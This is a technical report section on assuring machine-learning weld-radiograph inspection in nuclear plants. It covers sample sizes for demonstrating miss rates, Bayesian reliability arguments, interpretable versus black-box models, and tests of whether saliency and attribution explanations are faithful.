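If a model's true miss rate is p, its chance of finding the defect in one film is 1 − p, and its chance of finding the defects in all n films is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. A model that misses 1% of defects has a 90% chance of getting through ten films without a miss, so passing such a test shows very little. To claim a miss rate below p with 95% confidence, developers need enough films that a model with a miss rate of p would pass no more than 5% of the time:

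$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05, \quad\text{so}\quad n \ge \frac{\ln(0.05)}{\ln(1-p)}$$

For small values of p this is about 3 divided by p. A similar formula that allows for one miss gives larger numbers.

| Target miss rate | Defective films needed with no miss | Defective films needed with one miss | Time to collect the no-miss set at 200 defects a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 | Under two months |
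| 1% | 299 | 473 | A year and a half |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 | Fifteen years |

These films are for testing only, and training needs more. The industry's target of 90% detection at 95% confidence requires only 29 defective films if the model finds every defect, so meeting it is little evidence that the model can achieve a 1% miss rate.

A 95% confidence level means that the test would pass a model with exactly the maximum allowed miss rate only one time in twenty. It does not mean that a model that passes has a 95% chance of being good enough, because that chance also depends on how likely the model was to be good enough before the test.

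A model that meets the target can still easily fail this test. One that misses 0.5% of defects, half the 1% the target allows, has only a 22% chance of finding all 299. To have a 90% chance of passing, a model would need a true miss rate of about 0.035%, or one in 2,800. Developers who expect their model to be only slightly better than the target should therefore plan a larger test that allows for several misses.

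*CORE-RL* (2026), which applies such tests to systems that learn by trial and error, reports that the number of trials grows rapidly as the observed failure rate approaches the limit. It suggests starting with a small test and adding trials only while success still looks feasible. This saves effort but can weaken the test. Suppose a model passes if it misses nothing on 299 films, but if it misses exactly one, developers extend the test to 473 films and pass the model if it has no further misses. The second chance raises the probability that a model with a 1% miss rate passes from 5% to about 7.6%. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) uses confidence bounds that remain valid whenever the tester stops, which requires only a small multiple of the original number of tests.

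The choice of formula also affects how much testing is needed. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) proposes certifying AI systems with Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on how far an average can stray from its true value, and acknowledges that it is notoriously conservative. If a model finds all the defects in 299 films, the formula above supports a miss rate of 1%. Hoeffding's inequality supports only about 7%, and would need nearly 15,000 films to reach 1%. For a simple count of hits and misses, there is no good reason to do the extra testing.

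### How the assumptions fail

The calculation assumes that the test films are independent, representative of the films the model will receive, unused during development, and correctly labelled. If any of these assumptions is false, the test can make the model look much better than it is.

Films of the same weld are not independent. Suppose developers take ten films of each of 30 defective welds, and the model either finds a weld's defect in all ten films or misses it in all ten. They have 300 films but only 30 independent tests, so a perfect result supports a claimed miss rate of no more than 9.5%, rather than 1%. Films from the same welder, batch of material or X-ray source can cause a milder form of this problem. For software in general, *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) warns that ignoring even a very slight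 correlation between failures can, in the worst case, lead to dangerously optimistic claims.

Even a large test can give the wrong answer if its mix of films differs from the mix the model will meet in use. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) gives the example of a model that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. Testing it on 900 cats and 100 dogs gives 94% accuracy, while testing it on 100 cats and 900 dogs gives 86%. With the actual ratio in Germany, about four cats to three dogs, the figure is 90.7%. Either tester could have found this figure by weighting the results for cats and dogs by that ratio. The portable X-ray source in the earlier example had the same effect on the weld model's miss rate.

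To weight a test properly, testers need to know how often each condition occurs. Wiesbrock proposes listing the conditions in the operating domain and assigning them probabilities. Experts would supply the overall frequency of each condition and describe how conditions depend on one another, for example that it is warmer in summer than in winter. An algorithm then calculates the combined probabilities, which testers can use to draw representative cases or reweight old results. Wiesbrock demonstrates this on automatic trains. A weld workshop has fewer conditions to describe, but wrong frequency estimates would still put the wrong weights on the results.

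Developers who repeatedly use a test set can also pass by luck. Suppose they test 20 models that each have a true miss rate of 1% and a 5% chance of passing. If the results are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one model passes. Models tested on the same films tend to fail together, which lowers that chance, but picking the best of many results is still misleading. Someone outside the development team should hold the final test films and use them only once.

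Wrong labels are harder to notice. If radiographers labelled the films by eye, the labels will omit any defects they overlooked. If they missed 10% of defects and the model finds exactly the defects they found, it will get a perfect score but have a real miss rate of 10%. Developers can avoid this by cutting open some welds or checking them by another method. Conversely, a single sound weld wrongly labelled as defective can make a good model fail a test that allows no misses.

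### Rare defects and synthetic films

Weighting a test by expected use can hide a model's failure to find rare but serious defects. If two of the site's 200 defects each year are large cracks, a model that misses every large crack but finds everything else has a miss rate of 1%. It would meet the target while missing what may be the most dangerous flaws in the plant. Developers should therefore set a separate target for each serious type of defect. But testing a 1% target for large cracks would take 299 real examples, which the site would need about 150 years to produce.

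ONR recognises that good manufacturing produces few defects, and recommends deciding early whether data from other applications, or synthetic data, would be suitable. A workshop could deliberately make flawed welds and radiograph them. Developers could also insert images of real flaws into radiographs of sound welds, or simulate the whole radiographic process. Making flawed welds costs more than these two methods, but it uses real metal and real X-rays.

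Computer-generated films may provide far fewer independent tests than their number suggests. If developers make 3,000 films from 50 original flaws, the model may still fail on a kind of flaw that none of the 50 resembles. It could also learn to recognise traces left by the editing software. Adelard points out that even the most detailed simulation simplifies something, and that developers have little idea how such small differences from reality affect a trained model. It accepts simulated data as a supplement that could address weaknesses in other data, but considers it very difficult to build confidence in a model trained on simulated data alone.

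Developers can check synthetic films by comparing the model's results on them with its results on real films. Suppose a model finds every defect in 3,000 synthetic films but misses three in 150 real ones. The synthetic result seems to support a miss rate of 0.1%, but the real result is compatible with a rate of about 5%. The safety case should use the real result. Synthetic films are more useful for finding weaknesses, because a miss on a realistic synthetic crack is a good reason to investigate, while a detection is much weaker evidence that the model is reliable.

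### Combining tests with other evidence

An assessor usually knows something about a system before testing it, and Bayesian methods can take this into account. The assessor expresses beliefs about the failure rate as a prior distribution, which assigns a probability to each possible rate, and then updates it with the test results. A prior should capture all of the assessor's beliefs and nothing else, as *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) explains, but few assessors could honestly specify one that does.

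Conservative Bayesian inference asks for less. The assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports, and the method finds the prior that fits those beliefs and is least favourable to the claim. Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that a model's miss rate is no more than 0.1% and has no view about the other 10%. The claim is that the miss rate is no more than 1%. The least favourable prior puts the 90% at exactly 0.1% and the 10% just above 1%. If the model then finds every defect in n films, the odds that it is inadequate become:

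$$\frac{0.10}{0.90}\times\left(\frac{0.99}{0.999}\right)^{n}$$

The assessor can be 95% sure of the claim after 83 films, whereas the earlier formula requires 299. But an assessor who was only 50% sure at the start needs 326. The method therefore saves testing only for an assessor who already has good reason to trust the model.

Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, work out the least favourable prior for a different claim, that the software will handle a given number of future cases without failing. For the assessor who was 90% sure, their method gives only about an 80% chance that a model that passed 299 films will find all of next year's 200 defects. The least favourable prior for this claim puts the remaining 10% of the probability at a miss rate of about 0.4%. A model with that miss rate could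 easily pass the test and still miss a defect next year. Salako and Muhammad stress that a prior is conservative only for a particular claim, so an assessor who changes the claim has to repeat the calculation.

ONR's 2021 report recommends the method for cases where operational data is limited, such as road tests of autonomous vehicles. The 90% is hard to justify, however. For conventional software, an assessor can point to a careful development process, detailed analysis of the code and years of successful operation elsewhere. Adelard doubts that following good practice can prevent or remove errors in most trained models in the same way, so the development process is weaker evidence for them. Successful use on very similar welds would be better evidence, if someone had checked the results.

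### The limits of testing for very low failure rates

The testing problem is much older than modern machine learning. In 1993 Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA argued that nobody could feasibly measure the reliability of software whose failure could cost lives. The target for such software may be one failure in a billion hours. By the formula above, this requires about three billion hours of testing without a failure, or some 340,000 years. Running 1,000 copies at once would reduce this to 340 years.

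Butler and Finelli also rejected combining several less reliable programs, because the combination is very reliable only if the programs fail independently, and proving that can take as much testing as proving the reliability directly. The weld plant has the same problem on a small scale. To show with 95% confidence that ultrasound catches 90% of the model's misses, ultrasound must find all of 29 defects that the model missed. A model that misses two defects a year would take about fifteen years to produce them, which is as long as it would take to prove a 0.1% miss rate without ultrasonic inspection.

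Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in 1993 using Bayesian reasoning. If an assessor starts with no strong belief about a program and it runs for 1,000 hours without failing, it has only about a 50% chance of running for another 1,000 without failing. An assessor who wants high confidence that a program will run for a billion hours without failing must therefore test it for about that long or be nearly convinced before testing starts.

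Mathematical proof can reduce the amount of testing some programs need. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* considers proving a program correct on all but a small share of its expected inputs and testing only the remainder. If proof covers all but one in a million inputs, a target of one failure in a billion requires a failure rate of only one in 1,000 on the rest, which takes about 3,000 tests to show. But proof needs an exact definition of the correct output, and nobody has one for "this film shows a crack".

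Many ML components have targets far less strict than one failure in a billion. Pai's sign detector, with a target of two failures in 10,000, would need about 15,000 independent trials without a miss, which a fleet of aircraft could collect. The weld model could read 3,000 films showing defects quickly, but too few of them exist.

### Whether anyone can quantify an AI component's failure probability

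CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC wrote in 2024 that no method exists to quantify the failure probability of an AI component within a system. The statistical work seems to contradict this statement, which is too strong if taken literally. The weld proposal's target of 90% detection at 95% confidence is a limit on a failure probability, and a test with 29 suitable films could support it.

Pai treats the inputs as random, so even a fixed model, which always gives the same output for the same film, has a probability of failure. This is the sum of the probabilities of all the inputs that the model gets wrong, and testers can estimate it by sampling. It depends on the conditions of use as well as the model, so it can change even when the model stays the same.

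The regulators' position is much stronger if they mean a figure that an engineer could put into a plant's risk calculations and rely on as conditions change. The statistical methods of 2025 and 2026 make the necessary assumptions clearer and use test results more efficiently, but they cannot estimate performance in conditions that the tests did not represent. An engineer also cannot tell from an average miss rate whether the model is right about a particular film. The model's confidence scores might help with that, but only after someone has checked their calibration.

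After collecting real defects for about a year and a half, a weld plant could reasonably claim a 1% miss rate for a stated mix of defects, and it could keep checking that rate in use. The same evidence would not support a claim of 0.1%, so the plant would need to keep the ultrasonic inspection. It would also need physical reasons, and trials on deliberately flawed welds, to show that ultrasound finds the defects the model tends to miss.

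## Choosing between an interpretable model and an explained black box

A reviewer cannot learn what a model relies on from its miss rate, even if that rate is well measured. To address this, developers can either build an interpretable model or train a black box, a model too complicated for anyone to follow, and explain its outputs afterwards. Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024), in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, warn that "interpretability" and "explainability" have different and sometimes conflicting meanings across fields, so a safety case should state which approach it takes.

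### How interpretable models reach an output

A decision tree asks a series of questions about an input, and each answer determines the next question. A sparse tree has few enough questions for a person to read them all. A list of if-then rules is the simplest kind. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives one, built from Florida data, that predicts whether someone will be arrested within two years. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. An algorithm found these rules by minimising

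$$\text{share of training examples misclassified} + \lambda \times \text{number of rules}$$

If λ is 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only when it cuts the error by at least one percentage point.

A scoring system adds up points. Rudin's example predicts arrest within three years from five items, including one point for being 18 to 24 at release and minus one for being 40 or over. A total of 1 means a 50% risk, 2 means 73.1% and 3 means 88.1%. Anyone can calculate the risk by hand and see how much each item mattered.

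An additive model uses curves instead of points. Each input has its own curve, which gives the amount that the input adds to the total or takes away:

$$z = b + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + \dots$$

The model turns z into a probability with the same formula that a neural network uses for its score. In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), Caruana, Lou and colleagues built such a model to predict deaths from pneumonia. Its baseline, b, is about −2.2, which corresponds to a 10% risk. Being 86 adds 0.35 to z, which raises the risk to about 14% if the other curves contribute nothing. A temperature above 41.5°C adds at least 1 more, which raises the risk to at least about 30%. Some additive models, including this one, also have heat maps for pairs of inputs that act together.

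These designs need inputs that mean something individually, such as age. The brightness of one pixel means almost nothing, so interpretable image models need a different design. A prototype network stores patches of training images and measures how closely parts of a new image match them. In 2019 Chaofan Chen, Cynthia Rudin and colleagues built one that identifies birds and can show which stored patch of a head or wing led to its answer. A version for weld inspection might flag a film because one area closely matches a stored patch showing a crack.

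A concept bottleneck model has two stages. The first predicts concepts that people have named and labelled, and the second uses only those predictions to make the final decision (*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, 2025). For a weld film, the first stage might give 0.92 for porosity, 0.04 for a crack and 0.10 for slag (residue trapped in the metal), and the second would flag the film for porosity. If the radiographer sees that the apparent pores are dust on the film, they can set porosity to zero and rerun the second stage.

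### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

Rudin (2019) argues that people should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions because any explanation of a black box must be wrong somewhere. If the explanation matched the black box everywhere, nobody would need the black box. An explanation that matches 90% of the time is wrong about one output in ten, and users cannot tell which.

An explanation can also reproduce a model's outputs but misdescribe how the model produced them. The news organisation ProPublica approximated COMPAS, a commercial tool for predicting reoffending, with a simple model that used race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may depend only on things correlated with race, such as age and criminal history. Heatmaps can also be uninformative because they show which part of an image a network used, but not how the network used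 it. In one of Rudin's examples, the heatmaps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" on the same photograph look essentially alike.

Complexity also makes mistakes more likely. COMPAS needs more than 130 inputs, and if each has a 1% chance of a typing error, about 73% of forms will contain at least one. The three-rule list needs only age, sex and prior offences, and is about as accurate on the Florida data.

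Rudin suggests banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions wherever an interpretable model performs equally well. Her weaker proposal would only require developers to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives were. She accepts that interpretable models take more expertise and computing to build, and that companies may earn less from a model anyone can copy. The weaker proposal would suit nuclear regulators because it adds little burden and replaces a general argument about accuracy with figures for the specific application.

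London's argument that requiring explanations could push hospitals towards less accurate models also applies here. Selbæk and Hammer (2026) reply to Rudin with measurements on 13 real datasets in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*. They compare models by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Their black boxes averaged 0.917 and an interpretable additive model averaged 0.900. They also tried to rebuild the black boxes' predictions from post-hoc explanations alone, and the best method reached 0.895. They conclude that a black box with explanations keeps its accuracy and conveys nearly as much as the interpretable model.

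This supports black boxes less than it seems to. Selbæk and Hammer attribute the remaining gap to interactions between inputs, which their rebuilt predictors cannot represent. The explanations therefore leave out the part of the black box that made it more accurate than the additive model. Selbæk and Hammer also acknowledge that such figures cannot show whether someone can audit or contest a decision.

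Rudin concedes that explanations can expose some errors. One chest X-ray network had learned to use the word "portable", which appeared on images from portable machines. She writes that either an interpretable model or an explanation would have revealed this.

### Whether interpretability costs accuracy

On tabular data (rows and columns with meaningful headings), choosing an interpretable model usually sacrifices little accuracy. *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2024) compared seven additive models with seven common machine learning models on 20 datasets and found no strict trade-off between performance and interpretability.

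A larger comparison, *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025), was less favourable. It tested 16 types of model, including the explainable boosting machine (an additive model that builds its curves from many small trees), on 51 datasets. The top-ranked model was a neural network, and its rating implies it would beat the boosting machine on about five datasets in six. Both results can be true because a good additive model can match black boxes on many problems and still be slightly behind on average.

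| Data | Measure | Interpretable model | Black box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia deaths | AUC (higher is better) | 0.858 | 0.849 |
| Hospital readmissions | AUC | 0.783 | 0.784 |
| 13 real datasets | AUC | 0.900 | 0.917 |
| 51 datasets in TabArena | Average gap to the best error on each dataset (lower is better) | 14.4% | 6.4% |

A plain linear model had a performance gap of 30.6% in TabArena, so developers who try only the simplest interpretable model will overestimate how much performance they lose by choosing interpretability. Newer designs may reduce that loss further. *XNNTab* (2025) describes an interpretable neural network that matched standard black boxes on two datasets and performed slightly worse than the best of them on another.

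No single interpretable model is always best. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets. Explainable boosting machines did well overall, but on yes-or-no tasks most methods had overlapping results. The characteristics of a dataset did not reliably predict which method would perform best, so developers have to try several.

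Rudin objects that comparisons between models use fixed datasets, whereas in practice people improve the data once they understand the model. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%, and correcting problems found through the interpretable models helped much more than changing the algorithm. This is only one project, but engineers who control their own data collection could benefit in the same way.

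The evidence on images is more mixed. Rudin says developers can build in some interpretability without losing accuracy, but the 2019 bird network was up to 3.5 percentage points less accurate than the ordinary networks it was based on. In 2020 Pang Wei Koh and colleagues found that concept bottleneck models misidentified 20% to 24% of birds, compared with 17.5% for an ordinary network. On knee X-rays, however, they graded arthritis at least as well as an ordinary network. Doctors already grade knees by features such as bone spurs, which may explain the difference. Radiographers likewise judge welds by type of flaw, so the knee result is the closer precedent.

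Small losses matter if the target is strict. A loss of one percentage point would double the weld model's miss rate from 1% to 2%, and 0.4 defects a year would get past both inspections instead of 0.2.

### The model that learned asthma was protective

In the mid-1990s, researchers on a large project trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate, but a rule-based model trained on the same data learned that patients with asthma were less likely to die. The pattern was real because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that fewer of them died. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home could have denied patients with asthma that care.

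An accuracy test on the same hospitals' records could not have exposed this, because the asthma patients in the test data had received intensive care too. The researchers rejected the neural networks and chose logistic regression, a simple linear model. They knew how to correct a network for asthma, but they could not find out what other dangerous patterns it had learned.

When Caruana and colleagues trained their additive model on this data, its asthma graph showed the same error. In other graphs, chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also seemed to lower the risk, which the original project had missed. The researchers proposed either deleting the asthma term or redrawing its graph so that asthma raised the risk.

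*Interpretability, Then What?* (2022) describes how a physician and three researchers edited such a model. They removed the effect of asthma. They also raised the predicted risk for patients over 100, which had dropped sharply, to the level for slightly younger patients. The age edit affected 28 of the 5,000 patients in their sample, turned two correct predictions into false alarms and lowered accuracy by 0.0004.

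An edit like this makes a model look slightly worse in testing but makes it safer for deciding whom to admit. Caruana (2022) observes that the unedited model would be fine for a health insurer, which only needs to predict what will happen under existing care.

Edits also need justification. One data scientist who tried the editing software worried that people could add any relationship they wanted. The asthma edit is defensible because doctors knew where the pattern came from, although the data could not show how dangerous asthma would be without intensive care. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) suggests another repair, adding the missing feature to the data and retraining the model.

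A plant could make a similar mistake with welding records. If supervisors have the most difficult joints reworked before anyone radiographs them, the records will show few defects there, and a model will learn that difficult joints are safe.

### When an interpretable model cannot be interpreted

The most obvious problem with interpretable models is that they can grow too large to review. A decision tree with six levels of yes-or-no questions can have 64 endpoints, and one with ten levels can have 1,024. Billa and colleagues limited their trees to six levels for this reason. Rudin warns that common tree-building methods, which add one question at a time, may use 200 conditions where five would do. Additive models can also grow too large. Caruana and colleagues' readmission model had 4,456 terms, so they examined its predictions for three patients instead of the whole model. This can explain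 individual predictions, but a reviewer could easily miss another misleading term like the one for asthma among the thousands.

Prototype networks can fail because they measure similarity differently from how people judge it. In 2021 Adrian Hoffmann and colleagues showed that image changes too small to see could make a network match a stored bird's head to a patch that looked nothing like one. Image compression could also change the matches. A weld network might likewise match a stored crack to film grain in which a radiographer would see no resemblance.

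A less visible problem with concept bottleneck models is leakage, in which the concept scores carry information beyond the concepts themselves. A weld either has pores or does not, but its porosity score can be any number from 0 to 1. The first stage could give porous welds 0.90 on films from a fixed X-ray source and 0.95 on films from a portable one, and the second stage could use the difference. A person would see only "porosity" in both cases. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model that encoded the name of a basketball team in the concept "young" because the name helped to identify men.

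Leakage does not make a model less accurate, so ordinary tests will not reveal it. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) measures it as accuracy beyond the maximum achievable from the true concepts. If perfect knowledge of porosity, cracks and slag allowed at most 94% accuracy and the model reached 97%, at least three percentage points would have come from other information.

The hidden information may be useful. If developers don't include lack of fusion as a concept, the model may learn to encode signs of it in the slag score. A radiographer who corrects that score will then also remove those signs, which may make the decision worse.

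Developers can round each concept to yes or no before the second stage, as *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes. This leaves less room for hidden information but does not remove all of it. Some designs even give the second stage direct access to information from the image, according to *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026).

A low leakage figure can also mislead. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports concept-to-decision leakage of 0.052 for a standard concept bottleneck model and a range of 0.002 to 0.108 across four designs. But the design with the lowest leakage predicted its answer from the image, not from its concepts. Assessors should therefore also change the concepts and check that the decision changes as it should.

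### Choosing a model for the weld reader

Developers can make the choice in four steps:

1. **Start from the data.** For tabular data, try a scoring system or sparse tree, then an additive model, then a black box, and measure what each step gains. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) recommends this progression. For images, compare an ordinary network with a concept or prototype model.
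2. **Set the acceptable miss rate** before seeing any results.
3. **Consider the fallback.** If someone promptly and independently checks every output, the most accurate model is a reasonable choice. If not, prefer an interpretable model that meets the limit. Use a black box only if no interpretable model does and an independent safeguard can contain its errors.
4. **Check that people can follow the model.** Count its rules or terms, ask radiographers whether the prototypes look similar to them, and test for leakage.

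A concept bottleneck model is worth trying first for the weld reader because the system uses images, a missed flaw could release radioactive material, and nobody looks at most of the films it clears. The model's concepts should cover every type of flaw that matters, including lack of fusion, and films that fit none of the concepts should go to the radiographer.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that both models flag 5% of sound welds, but the ordinary network misses 1% of defects and the concept model misses 1.5%. On 300 defective films, the ordinary network would miss about three and the concept model four or five, a difference that could easily be chance. If the difference is real, the concept model would let 0.3 defects a year past both inspections, which is over the limit of 0.2.

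The developers could then lower the concept model's threshold. If that cut its miss rate to 1% but raised false alarms to 8%, the radiographer would read 594 more films a year, or two to three each working day. The plant should accept that extra work to get a model whose reasoning its staff can check. If no workable threshold gives a 1% miss rate, the ordinary network is the better choice, provided the plant keeps the ultrasonic inspection and the developers first investigate what the network relies on.

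## Producing explanations and testing whether they are faithful

A plant that chooses an ordinary network for its weld films still has to find out what the network relies on. Developers usually start with post-hoc explanations because free software can produce them quickly for almost any model. Checking whether an explanation is faithful takes much longer, and researchers still disagree about how to do it.

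Most of these methods produce feature attributions, which are numbers that measure how much each part of the input contributed to the output. A part can be a pixel, a patch of the film or, in tabular data, a column such as weld thickness.

### Maps made from gradients

The simplest attribution is the gradient, which measures how much the score would change if one pixel became slightly brighter. Training uses gradients to adjust the weights, and similar software can calculate them for every pixel at once. Colouring each pixel by the size of its gradient gives a saliency map.

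A gradient describes only the effect of tiny changes in the input. Suppose the score rises steadily from 0.1 to 0.9 as a spot's darkness increases from 0 to 0.5, then stays at 0.9 at any greater darkness. (All the weld numbers in this section are invented.) At a darkness of 0.8 the gradient is zero, so the map is blank at the spot that triggered the alarm.

Integrated gradients, a method from 2017, avoids this by starting from a baseline, an input meant to contain no evidence. The software moves from the baseline to the real film in small steps, averages each pixel's gradient along the way and multiplies it by the pixel's total change:

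$$\text{attribution}_j=(x_j-b_j)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial s}{\partial x_j}\big(b+\alpha(x-b)\big)\,d\alpha$$

Here x is the film, b the baseline and s the score. If the baseline is a bright, blank film, the dark spot's gradient is 1.6 for the first 62.5% of the path and zero after that, so it averages 1.0. Multiplying this average by the change in darkness, 0.8, gives an attribution of 0.8, which equals the rise in the score.

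Many users choose a black image as the baseline instead. Pores are dark on film, so the path would run from a darkness of 1 to 0.8. The score never changes over that range, so the spot would get an attribution of zero. An assessor therefore needs to know the baseline to interpret a map.

Class activation maps highlight larger areas. The last image-processing layer of a network produces a stack of coarse grids, each responding to one kind of pattern, and the final layer gives each grid a weight. In the procedure that *CheXpedition* (2020) describes for chest X-rays, the software adds up the weighted grids, scales the result by the model's output probability, enlarges it and overlays it on the X-ray. Grad-CAM, a common version, calculates the weights from gradients, so it works with more kinds of network. The maps are smooth and easy to read, but if a 7 × 7 grid covers a film of 1,000 × 1,000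 pixels, each cell is over 140 pixels wide, and a small pore would fill only a fraction of it.

### Methods that need only the outputs

LIME works even if a supplier refuses to disclose the network's weights. It divides the film into patches, makes many copies with random patches greyed out, and records the model's score for each copy. It then fits a simple linear formula to those scores, giving more weight to the copies most like the original. Each patch's coefficient in the formula is its attribution. Changing the patch size can change the attributions.

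A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the input that would have altered the decision. If the threshold is 0.40 and a film scores 0.62, the software might report that the model would have cleared the weld if the dark spot had been 0.4 mm shorter. Anyone can check this by running the altered film through the model. But the software searches for the smallest change that works, which can be noise too faint to see, so developers have to restrict the search to realistic films. Even then, one film can have many counterfactuals.

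SHAP borrows Shapley values from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members. It adds the features one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much the score rises when each one joins. For n features this comes to:

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]$$

The sum covers every set S of features that excludes feature i, and v(S) is the score when the model has only the features in S. With 20 features there are over a million sets in total, so the software usually samples them.

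Suppose a model scores a suspect area from its density (how dark it is) and its shape. The score is 0.1 with neither feature, 0.5 with density only, 0.2 with shape only and 0.9 with both. Density raises the score by 0.4 if it is added first and by 0.7 if it is added second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.55. Shape raises the score by 0.1 or 0.4, so its Shapley value is 0.25. The two values sum to 0.8, the full rise from 0.1 to 0.9.

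But the model cannot run with a feature missing, so the software has to substitute a value. The numbers above are based on substituting the density and shape of a typical sound weld. Developers who had collected only images of defects, as in the UK sandbox, might instead use the average density in their own data, which is much darker than that of a sound weld.

| Features taken from the film | Score with a sound weld's density as baseline | Score with an average defect's density as baseline |
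|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Density only | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Shape only | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Both | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| **Shapley value of density** | **0.55** | **0.10** |
| **Shapley value of shape** | **0.25** | **0.40** |

Shape is now four times as important as density, even though the model and the film are the same. Both answers are correct, since one explains why the film scores higher than a sound weld would, and the other explains why it scores higher than it would with the density of an ordinary defect.

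### Randomising the weights

Saliency maps often look convincing, but that is poor evidence that they are faithful. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output end, and recalculated its maps. A network with random weights has learned nothing about birds, so its map for a photograph of a bird should differ from the trained network's.

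Gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed when the researchers randomised the model's layers. Maps from guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients to give a cleaner picture, stayed the same however many layers they randomised. These maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines objects and needs no training. With integrated gradients, the signs of the attributions no longer matched the originals, but the bird in the image was still visible, and a viewer could easily have taken the map for a real explanation.

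The researchers also trained networks on images with shuffled labels until the networks had memorised over 95% of the labels. These networks did no better than guessing on new images, but their integrated-gradients maps still showed the shape of the handwritten digit in each image.

*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) again found that methods which leave the gradients unmodified produce different maps when the network's weights are randomised, although the results depend on how the tester randomises them. The check takes little compute and can rule out a method, but it can't show that a method is faithful, because a map can depend on the weights and still misrepresent how the network uses them.

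### Deleting what the map highlights

A deletion test replaces the pixels the map highlights most with a neutral value, then the next most highlighted, and records how fast the score falls. If deleting the top 5% of pixels cuts a film's score from 0.9 to 0.3, and deleting a random 5% cuts it only to 0.85, the highlighted pixels probably matter to the model's score.

But nobody has yet found a neutral replacement for deleted pixels. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, tested over 15 attribution methods on more than 2,000 photographs, filling the deleted pixels with noise, black, local averages and other substitutes. The ranking of the methods changed with the substitute. They also proved that the best method depends on the substitute even for a linear model. For example, a model's score might be twice the first pixel plus the second, with pixel values of 0.1 and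 0.9. Blacking out the first pixel lowers the score by 0.2 and blacking out the second lowers it by 0.9, so a good map should rank the second pixel higher. But adding the same amount of noise to either pixel has twice the effect on the score when it is added to the first, so by that test a good map should rank the first pixel higher.

Each existing substitute that Picard and colleagues tested either failed to remove the information or made images very unlike those the network was trained on. In the second case, the score may fall because the image is strange rather than because it has lost evidence. They designed a substitute for each network that balances these two problems better but does not eliminate them.

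Text models have the same difficulty. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) found that LIME and KernelSHAP, a sampling version of SHAP, identified important words better than a random ranking. Replacing words with a mask symbol instead of deleting them lowered KernelSHAP's score on one task from 0.658 to 0.584, though KernelSHAP kept its lead.

Testers can also do the reverse and keep only the highlighted part. Suppose a film with two pores scores 0.9 and would score the same with either pore alone. A map that highlights one pore passes if the tester keeps only that pore but fails if the tester deletes it, because the score stays at 0.9 in both cases. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) shows that these two measures can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders,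 and concludes that auditors must justify their choice of measure by what the explanation is for. For example, a map of one pore is enough for a radiographer who wants to know why the model flagged a film, but not for a repair team that must find every pore.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that one common measure of faithfulness checks whether the attributions add up to the change in output, which methods such as SHAP satisfy by design. Passing it is therefore weak evidence that an explanation is faithful. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) sets a more useful standard, which requires attributions to predict the effects of stated changes to the input within a stated tolerance and treats comparisons with unrealistic inputs as invalid. Gradients often fail to predict these effects because they describe only tiny changes, and deletion-based methods rely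 on unrealistic inputs.

### Planting a shortcut

When developers have no known right answer to check an explanation against, they can create one by planting a shortcut in the training data. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, pasted a hospital tag onto hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty, and trained a network to estimate bone age. To confirm that a network used a planted shortcut, they added the shortcut to other images and required the network's prediction to switch to the linked class for over 85% of them.

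On films with the tag, all four gradient-based methods highlighted it. The average similarity between their maps and the ideal answer ranged from 0.65 to 0.81, where 1 means identical. But the methods also highlighted the tag when the network did not use it, with similarities of 0.46 to 0.61. A bright patch over a marking is therefore only weak evidence that the model uses it.

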